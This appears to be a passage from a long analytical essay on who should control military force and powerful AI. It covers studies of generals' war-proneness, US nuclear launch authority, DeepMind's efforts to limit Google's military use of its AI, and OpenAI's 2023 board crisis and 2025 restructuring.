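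In *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), the same two political scientists used surveys to explain this pattern. Civilian leaders who had never served were more willing to use force for goals such as protecting human rights, and to use it in small steps. Officers preferred to fight for traditional security interests and with overwhelming force. An officer with these views might object to a minor intervention that a politician thinks carries little risk, then demand a far larger attack if the politician goes ahead.

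Most veterans in the cabinet or Congress were not career officers, and many had served only briefly in a big war. The share of veterans in government also rises after such wars, when a country may be tired of fighting regardless of who governs it. Gelpi and Feaver's findings are therefore better evidence about whom to elect or take advice from than about what generals would do with more authority.

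In *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, Sechser (2004) compared states and found that those under military government were significantly more likely to start militarised conflicts than those under civilian control. He suggested that officers have strong incentives to promote the use of force, but hold back when civilians can punish them if it goes wrong. If he is right, American officers are cautious partly because they answer to civilians, and they might become less cautious if they had final authority.

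*Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim 2016) challenges this kind of finding. A country in danger of losing territory to a neighbour builds up its army, and a strong army can take power more easily. The same threat makes fighting more likely, so military rule and war could occur together without one causing the other. Once Kim controlled for territorial rivalries, the link between military regimes and starting conflicts disappeared. The most belligerent governments in his data were civilian dictatorships dominated by one person. This is a strong objection to blaming soldiers for the record of military regimes, but it leaves open whether civilian oversight restrains soldiers.

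Some scholars doubt that civilian control reduces the use of force. *How Civilian Control May Breed the Use of Force* argues that strong civilian control can encourage military action by making it seem more legitimate to the public, when the political culture is already militaristic and an outside event acts as a trigger.

### Leaders who served but never fought

Horowitz and Stam collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004 and checked which of them started militarised disputes. They thought that military service makes people more comfortable with force, but that those who have fought also learn the harm it does. They therefore expected leaders who had served without fighting, such as Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, to be the most likely to start disputes and wars.

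The data fitted this prediction. The 2012 draft estimated each leader's chance of starting a dispute in a given year, after allowing for the country's power, recent threats and other factors.

| Leader's background | Estimated chance of starting a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Military service with combat | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
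| Former rebel, and military service without combat | 24% |

Military service without combat also roughly doubled a leader's odds of starting a war. Horowitz and Stam revised their estimates of these effects before publishing their article in 2014, but they kept the main conclusion.

This finding may not apply to elected presidents. When the draft paper separated the harshest autocracies from all other countries, service without combat raised the yearly chance of a dispute by about 15 percentage points in the autocracies, and combat experience raised it by about eight. In the other countries, service without combat added only about one point, too little to distinguish from chance, and combat experience made no clear difference either. Horowitz and Stam suggest that harsh autocracies tend to promote the soldiers whom combat has made more aggressive, whereas democracies screen them out. For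 instance, Americans elected Dwight Eisenhower but not Douglas MacArthur or Curtis LeMay.

Combat can make soldiers more hawkish. In *The Political Legacies of Combat* (2015), Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Dan Miodownik compared former Israeli soldiers who had fought with otherwise similar ones who had not. They could do this because the army uses health rankings to decide who is eligible for combat. Combat hardened the soldiers' attitudes towards the enemy, reduced their support for negotiation and made them more likely to vote for hawkish parties. This is better evidence of cause and effect than most studies of leaders can offer. But it concerns mostly young conscripts in one long conflict, and someone who votes for a hawkish party bears much less responsibility than a general who recommends a war.

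War games let researchers watch people make decisions about nuclear weapons that leaders have rarely faced. Reid Pauly examined Cold War games in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018). The players, drawn from the American national security elite, were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents that had none. Officers and civilians often played together, so the games provide little evidence about which group was more careful. The players also knew that nobody would die, so they may have acted differently than they would in a real crisis.

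Being slower to use force is not always better, since a country may regret staying out of a war. In a Duke University dissertation, Tier (2021) reviewed American decisions on the use of force and found that they turned out no better when the military's preferences prevailed over civilians'.

The studies conflict partly because some measured advisers in Washington, who can lose an argument and go back to work the next day, and others measured military dictators, who may face prison or death after losing power. The American evidence gives little support to the idea that generals are keener than politicians to start wars, but it suggests that they favour more force once a war is under way. This matters for AI because a commander would probably have the most freedom to use it during a war.

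### The president's sole authority

Caution among officers helps only if they have a say in the decision, and they may not have one over American nuclear weapons. The president alone can order their use, without the agreement of Congress, the cabinet or any general. This power rests on the president's position as commander in chief and on practice that began under Truman, rather than on any single statute.

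A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase containing the attack options and secure communications equipment. The president would normally hold a call with the secretary of war and senior commanders, but can cut it short or leave people out. To order an attack, the president contacts the Pentagon's command centre and reads out a code from a card. The code confirms the president's identity, and nobody in the command centre has to judge whether the decision is wise. Officers there then send an encrypted message to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers. The crews check that the message is genuine, and at least two people must act together to launch. Land-based missiles could launch within minutes of the president's order.

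The requirement for two people guards against a rogue officer or a forged order, but not against a genuine order from a president who is confused, drunk or reckless.

The main argument for this system is speed. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take much less, so a committee might not decide in time. Sole authority also keeps the decision with an elected civilian, as Truman wanted. Both arguments are weaker when the United States is considering striking first, because there may be days to consult Congress, but the same law and procedure still apply.

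Officers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, and military law punishes disobedience only if the order was lawful. But troops must presume that an order is lawful, and they disobey at their own risk, unless it is plainly criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Military lawyers have already reviewed the prepared nuclear options, which makes it harder for an officer to call one plainly criminal. The law of war would still require an attack to be necessary and proportionate. A general on a call with the president may have enough information to judge this, but a missile crew does not.

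General Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in November 2017 that he would have refused to proceed with an order if he had doubts about its legality. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know. General John Hyten, the commander at the time, said a few days later that if an order was illegal, he would tell the president so, and the two would then look for a legal option.

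Officers also cannot refuse a lawful but foolish order on legal grounds. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off missile duty and later discharged him. It had a reason, because an officer who might not launch on command weakens deterrence. But Hering had identified the weakest point in the system, and his superiors had no good answer to his question.

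Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops in June 2025. About 80% understood that they must disobey illegal orders, and 9% said they would obey any order. Disobeying an illegal order during a crisis is much harder than recognizing the duty in a survey. Discussing the duty has also become more politically dangerous. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders, and President Trump accused them of sedition.

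### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

Senior officials have twice tried to add a check of their own. In the summer of 1974, President Nixon was close to losing office over Watergate, and people around him worried about his drinking and state of mind. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told military leaders to check any unusual White House order with him before acting on it. Schlesinger was a civilian, but his plan depended on officers delaying a presidential order, and he had no clear legal power to require that. Nixon resigned in August, and the plan was never tested.

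General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did something similar in January 2021, two days after a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. He met the officers who ran the Pentagon's command centre. According to *Peril* (2021), by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, he reminded them of the procedure for a nuclear launch, told them he had to be part of it and asked each to confirm that they understood. He also called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not about to attack.

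By law, the chairman advises the president and commands no forces. Milley told the Senate that September that he had never tried to insert himself into the chain of command, but was part of the chain of communication. He also said that civilian officials knew about his calls to China and that he had been certain Trump did not intend to attack. By this account, he was only insisting on normal procedure. But a president may lawfully leave the chairman out, so an officer who waited for Milley could have been delaying a valid order.

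Milley's strongest critics included Trump's supporters but also Alexander Vindman, a retired Army officer who had testified against Trump in his first impeachment. Vindman said that if the story was true, Milley had usurped civilian authority and should resign. Any power that lets a general stop an unstable president would also let him stop a stable one whose policy he dislikes. LeMay sincerely believed that Kennedy's blockade would lead to war. If the chiefs had felt entitled in 1962 to protect the country from what they saw as a president's bad judgement, they might have attacked Cuba.

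In an open letter in September 2022, former secretaries of defense and chairmen of the Joint Chiefs wrote that the military must make sure its orders are legal but must carry out legal orders even when it doubts their wisdom. In their view, elected civilians have a right to be wrong. The National Defense University has included the letter in its course reader for senior officers. The letter's rule is sound for most policies because voters and Congress can correct a mistake later, but it is much harder to accept for a nuclear launch or any use of AI that nobody could undo.

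Informal checks are also fragile, because a president chooses the top officers and can dismiss them. In February 2025 Trump fired Milley's successor, General Charles Brown, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth moved to replace the services' top lawyers, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Such changes are within a president's rights, but they can remove the people most likely to question an order. AI could weaken these checks further if it took over the work of officers who might refuse.

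A better arrangement would legally require a second person's consent, as Soviet procedure apparently did aboard B-59. Congress could, for example, require the secretary of war and the attorney general to agree to a nuclear first strike. Both are civilians, so the generals would gain no veto over the president. The check would be modest because the president appoints both, but they would have a clear right to refuse.

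### The missing evidence on technology executives

Military officers have a long, mixed record on the use of force, but there are no comparable data on technology executives. No chief executive of an AI company has commanded an army or decided whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and there are too few such executives for a statistical study. There is therefore no track record to support the claim that executives would be more restrained than generals.

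Heads of state who never served in the military may be a poor guide to how AI executives would use force. They had the lowest rate of starting disputes in Horowitz and Stam's data, but they also had generals to advise them, and many had voters or a ruling party to fear. An executive with control of a very powerful AI system might have neither those advisers nor those political constraints.

Sechser argues that officers are cautious because civilians can punish them for a failed military venture, and this explanation may be more useful for judging AI developers. If he is right, a developer's restraint would also depend on whether a board, a parent company or a government could overrule or remove its leaders. AI companies have tried several such arrangements, and we can examine how they have worked even though no executive has had to decide whether to go to war.

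## DeepMind's attempts to limit Google's power over its AI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. When they sold the company to Google in January 2014, they tried to make Google accept limits on how it could use their technology. This was one of the first attempts to bind the owner of an AI developer, and enough time has passed to see how the limits held up.

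DeepMind's founders sold the company largely because they needed more computing resources. *Book review*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, says Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. Elon Musk was the alternative, but it was doubtful that he could raise the money. The reviewer thinks DeepMind could have stayed independent, though with difficulty, and cites the later examples of OpenAI and Anthropic.

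### The terms of the 2014 sale

According to Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Google promised that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. Turner is a research scientist who resigned over Google's military work, so he is not a neutral source. But when an interviewer later told Hassabis that he had signed a contract to this effect, Hassabis did not dispute it.

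Google also agreed to set up an ethics board. According to 9to5Google's summary of Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. If DeepMind built AGI, the ethics board would have sole control of it.

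On paper, this gave a private board more power over AGI than the scientists of 1945 sought over the bomb. However, the public learned of the board only through a leak. Three years after the sale, the Guardian reported that DeepMind still refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. A secret board might have restrained Google, but nobody outside Google could have held it accountable.

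The agreement was also hard to enforce because, once Google owned DeepMind, the people with the most reason to enforce it worked for the company it was supposed to restrain. Neither company published the text, so outsiders cannot tell whether the founders could have gone to court over a breach.

DeepMind's health business was an early test of its independence. Its Streams app used patient data to help doctors and nurses in British hospitals, and the company had repeatedly promised never to share data with its parent. In November 2018 the founders announced that Google would take over the app. The hospitals kept legal control of their patients' records, but MIT Technology Review wrote that DeepMind seemed to be weakening its commitment. The promise depended on a separation between the two companies that Google could end by reorganising them.

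### The talks over a separate legal structure

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence. Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that they proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use. A non-profit has no shareholders with a claim on its profits, so its directors would have had less reason to sell a powerful system to the highest bidder. Turner describes another version of the plan, which would have given DeepMind a semi-independent board.

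Google ended the talks in late April 2021. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) pointed out that Google had a strong commercial reason to do so, since it was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make some money from the research. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it. Under the founders' plan, Google might have kept paying these bills without being able to use the most valuable result, which few owners would agree to. The founders could have insisted on these terms only before the sale, when Google still needed their consent.

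Singh reported that after the talks, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. This was very different from the 2014 board, which would have controlled AGI.

Hassabis has since said that the negotiations taught him to stop relying on formal rules. In passages from Mallaby's book that Turner quotes, he says he had wanted a "trustless" arrangement, meaning it would keep the technology safe without anyone having to trust Google. He came to think that a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that a charter written years in advance would set the wrong limits. He chose to earn Google's trust instead, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

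Turner replies that an insider with a say in decisions faces the same pressure in a crisis as a board does, with worse incentives. An executive owns shares in the company, has friends there and has built a career on it. Hassabis has a point about rules, since nobody in 2014 knew what AI would look like a decade later. But outsiders cannot observe private influence, so they cannot tell whether Hassabis talked Google out of many bad ideas or none.

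Influence of this kind also depends on who holds the job. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, Google's main AI model, without the chief executive title. He reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google. Hassabis may still influence Pichai, but he no longer manages the people who build the models.

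### Project Maven and the principles of 2018

Google's employees had more success than DeepMind's founders, at least for a while. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 employees signed a letter to Pichai arguing that Google should not be in the business of war. The letter eventually had about 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen employees resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

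Pichai then published a set of AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue. According to DatacenterDynamics, these were technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone to do so, and surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai said Google would still help armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The phrase "principal purpose" was open to interpretation, because software that finds objects in drone footage can help an officer choose a target or avoid a school.

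The principles may have cost Google some business. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. But Google also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, and it might well have lost to Amazon or Microsoft anyway, so its withdrawal is weaker evidence of restraint than the size of the contract suggests.

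DeepMind went further than its parent company in 2018, when DeepMind, its founders and Google's Jeff Dean signed a public pledge not to help anyone develop, make, trade or use "lethal autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

Google withdrew from Maven in 2018 after its employees protested. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some defence officials were still reluctant to rely on the company for that reason, according to an extract in Turner's essay. The protest did not end Maven, which continued with other contractors and later played a part in combat.

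### The 2024 letter and the end of the weapons pledge

Armed forces could get DeepMind's technology even if its researchers never worked on a weapon. Google Cloud, a separate division, sold services that included DeepMind's AI. The Israeli government was one of its customers, under a contract called Project Nimbus. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against this contract.

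DeepMind staff then urged Google to drop its contracts with military organisations in a letter dated 16 May 2024. According to TIME, nearly 200 people signed it, arguing that the contracts broke Google's AI rules. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* estimated that the signatories made up about 5% of DeepMind's staff. Google maintained that Nimbus was not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence, but Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that Nimbus supplied AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons makers.

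On 4 February 2025, Google removed its 2018 pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles. In the new text, it promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", as quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). This wording could still rule out some uses, but only if Google's managers interpret it that way. An employee could much more easily check a particular contract against the 2018 pledges.

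Hassabis defended the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. According to Fortune (2025), they described a "global competition" for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". A second article in Fortune (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared the administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, though he said he had no inside information.

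In a later interview, Hassabis said he did not feel he had compromised. He argued that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could still take for granted that democratic values would win. He also said the company's principles had not changed, because the basic test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

The first of these arguments is much better than the second. Russia had invaded Ukraine since the principles came out, and someone who opposed military AI in 2018 could reasonably have reconsidered. But Google had replaced a list of things it would not do with a promise to weigh each case, which is a real change. Turner objects that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. He adds that a company could work with democratic governments and still refuse particular uses.

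### Petitions, resignations and a union

Google's internal review still stopped some military work after 2025. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal was among the successful ones. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, show that the decision followed an ethics review.

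That month about 250 employees signed a petition Turner had organised, asking Dean to stop any military deal that crossed basic red lines. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a seven-person body that would review defence contracts. Its members could only advise, but if Google's leaders overruled them, all the company's AI employees would learn of it in a yearly report. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the plan. Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

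In April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Google signed a contract for classified work anyway, allowing the Pentagon to use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose.

Staff in Britain responded by trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI lab, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on routing power through electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were leaving, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

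On 12 November two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that resolves disputes over union recognition. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a WIRED report that the application covers about 1,000 staff. A union official said that management had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. The vote had not yet taken place at the start of December. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number of staff at 1,200 and reports that the organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology for automated killing.

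Winning the vote would not secure this right. When the committee orders a British employer to recognise a union, the employer normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google would discuss anything else only if it chose to. Even with a right to refuse, employees could withhold only their own work, and Google could give the project to somebody else or sell an existing model.

### Whether trusting a lab means trusting its owner

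DeepMind's history suggests that a lab's promises hold only as long as its owner is willing to keep them. Google controlled the money and the computers, and its cloud division controlled the sales. By 2026, Google had rejected the independent structure and was selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces. Governments and members of the public who trusted Hassabis in 2014 were therefore relying on the people who would run Google ten years later.

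Hassabis co-wrote the post that defended dropping the pledges, so Google did not simply overrule him on military work. He may have meant what he wrote, in which case an independent DeepMind might have made the same choice. Separation from Google would have protected the 2014 terms from Google's commercial interests, but not from the founders changing their minds. Protecting the terms from both would have required someone outside the company with the power to block changes to them.

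Employees came closest to having the power to limit Google's control over its AI. Their 2018 protest against Project Maven produced a policy that lasted more than six years. They succeeded partly because the contract was small and skilled researchers were hard to replace. Good researchers were still scarce in 2026, but the government was putting much more pressure on AI companies, and Google had shown that it would fire protesters.

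Another objection to relying on staff is that nobody elected Google's engineers, and many voters would not want them to decide what their country's armed forces can use. This objection would be stronger if the engineers could have stopped the Pentagon from buying AI elsewhere, but they exercised roughly the same freedom that any supplier has to turn down a customer.

Some of Google's leading researchers now think they need to be outside the company to make such choices. Dean left in August 2026 to cofound Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Nolan reported that Dean said working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the computing power.

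## OpenAI's board and the removal of Sam Altman

Unlike DeepMind's founders, who tried to restrain the company that had bought them, OpenAI's founders tried to avoid having an owner. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others set up OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, and its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, by then the chief executive, but he was back within five days. His dismissal and return are the clearest test so far of whether an AI developer can hold its own leader to account.

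### The founders and the "AGI dictatorship"

Many of the founders' early emails are public because Musk later sued the company. OpenAI (2024) released a batch of them to defend itself, so the selection favours it. Some of the emails are unflattering to Altman too, however.

In November 2015 Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". By mid-2017 the founders had realised that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power, more than they expected to raise in donations. Brockman wrote to Musk in July that OpenAI should be a non-profit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)". He did not explain which part of the government he meant or who would be in charge.

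Musk wanted a majority of the shares in the new company, the job of chief executive and initial control, which he described as temporary. He had in mind a board of 12 to 16 people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence, and wrote that if everyone else on it opposed him and his allies, "we should probably lose".

Sutskever and Brockman doubted that this would happen. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk was worried that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" at DeepMind. Sutskever and Brockman shared this worry but thought it was a bad reason to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him and how AGI connected to his political goals, and told him they had not been able to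 fully trust his judgement.

Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later and left the board in February 2018. Altman eventually became chief executive, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman disagreed with Musk, who had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They predicted that a company on track to build AGI would matter more than any individual in it. That prediction turned out badly six years later, when nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave and the threat decided who ran the company.

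### What the board could do

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped its investors' returns, and placed it under the non-profit. The non-profit's board governed everything OpenAI did. The board's independent members held no shares, according to OpenAI (2023). Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board.

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive. A non-profit has no shareholders, so no investor could outvote or replace the directors.

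On paper, this was close to what the founders had wanted in 2017. One weakness, which they had discussed little, was that the directors answered to nobody either. They chose their own successors, and the public had no say.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman over a video call while he was in Las Vegas. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered their work. They also removed Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of this only minutes before the public did. Brockman quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports of three more departures, including the director of research.

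On Saturday, investors began pressing the board to reverse its decision. The announcement had given no example of what Altman had concealed, so others supplied explanations. Fortune (2023) relayed anonymous claims that Altman and Sutskever had fallen out over safety and how fast to sell products. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not financial or safety misconduct.

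On Sunday, Altman went to the office to negotiate. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace him, was working to bring him back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the video site Twitch.

On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff then published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees signed at first, and the total soon passed 700 (738 by one widely reported count). According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. Sutskever also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

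Late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat credible. Microsoft had the money and the computers, and it already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. If the directors had held out, Altman and most of his researchers could have carried on with the same work at an ordinary company, where the directors had no authority. In their letter, the staff accused the board of telling executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". That was a defensible reading of the non-profit's legal duties, but destroying OpenAI would have moved the project to Microsoft rather than ended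 it.

### The board's case and Altman's

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's, Altman misled other directors to try to push her off the board.

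Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo to the independent directors in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the material came from Murati, which makes her effort to reinstate Altman hard to explain, unless she had not expected the board to act as it did.

Altman has called the episode a failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included, and has said that he should have handled his dispute with Toner more gracefully. Taylor and Summers defended him in a reply to Toner, writing that they had found Altman forthcoming and that ChatGPT had started as a research project built on a model that had been available for months.

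The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found a breakdown in trust and had not found that safety concerns prompted the dismissal. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still describes that conclusion as part of a contested history. The firm also concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Altman rejoined the board on the day of the announcement. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the directors who oversaw it had gained their seats through the deal that brought Altman back. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read thousands of documents, so the review deserves some weight, but less than an outside inquiry would.

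Trust and safety are also less distinct than they sound, because part-time directors cannot inspect a model themselves and depend on the chief executive to tell them how the company tested it. If they think his answers are unreliable, they cannot oversee safety, even if they have no complaint about any particular product.

The directors had the authority to remove Altman and may have had good reasons, but they prepared badly. They had not secured Murati's support or warned Microsoft in time to win it over, and they expected hundreds of employees to accept the removal without an explanation. The employees also had a financial interest in the outcome, because the crisis threatened a sale of their shares that OpenAI was arranging at a valuation of about $86 billion. Nobody can tell how much loyalty to Altman, anger at the board and concern for their savings each motivated the staff, and many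 probably felt all three.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business, which had allowed the board to dismiss Altman. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, the original plan would have made the business a typical public benefit corporation and the non-profit a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety.

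OpenAI is a Delaware non-profit with its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", though only Delawareans elect the attorney general. After Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California objected to the planned recapitalization, OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control. It completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025.

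The non-profit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* shows how shares were divided at closing.

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

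The foundation also has a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft retained access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, through 2032, Fortune (2025) reported.

Shareholdings do not determine who runs the company. The foundation holds a special class of stock that lets it appoint all the directors of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out further conditions:

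- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings. A second foundation director also had to stay off that board within a year.
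- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a loss of its right to appoint directors.

The notice period gives Bonta three weeks to persuade the foundation or go to court, though not a veto. Still, a future board in a similar fight might have a public official's support, which the directors lacked in 2023.

### Who can stop a release now

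As chief executive, Altman or someone he designates still usually decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal safety group assesses it and makes recommendations, according to Stokel-Walker. The foundation's committee can overrule that decision. The foundation could also replace the company's directors, who could then replace Altman. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI held back a model on safety grounds in September 2026, but a company can hold back a model without its committee overruling anyone.

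Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. This slightly overstates the case, since the directors did try to exert control in 2023 by removing Altman, and lost their seats as a result. Experts who spoke to CalMatters also saw many ways the for-profit company could end up in charge.

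The most obvious problem is that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final deal protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have, but that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a reason to hesitate over a long halt, since most of its wealth is OpenAI stock and a long halt would reduce what it can give away.

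Some directors also have outside financial interests. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that about two months after the deal with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. Their shares do not prove that the contract is bad for OpenAI. But in 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had objected to buying Cerebras through Musk's carmaker, Tesla, because Tesla's duty to its shareholders would conflict with OpenAI's mission.

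OpenAI's choice of its newest directors suggests that it is trying to reassure two audiences. In July 2026 it added the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions, to its board. He sits only on that board and joined the safety committee. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he no longer takes part in evaluating models or in anything to do with OpenAI.

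In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that the board wanted more than a friendly expert. But he has only one vote, and he asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify. By that standard, the committee's power to halt a release remains unproven until the committee has publicly used it against the chief executive's wishes.

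### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. A filing by his lawyers, which OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* quotes and disputes, relied partly on Brockman's private diary from November 2017. Musk also had a commercial motive, since he had founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023.

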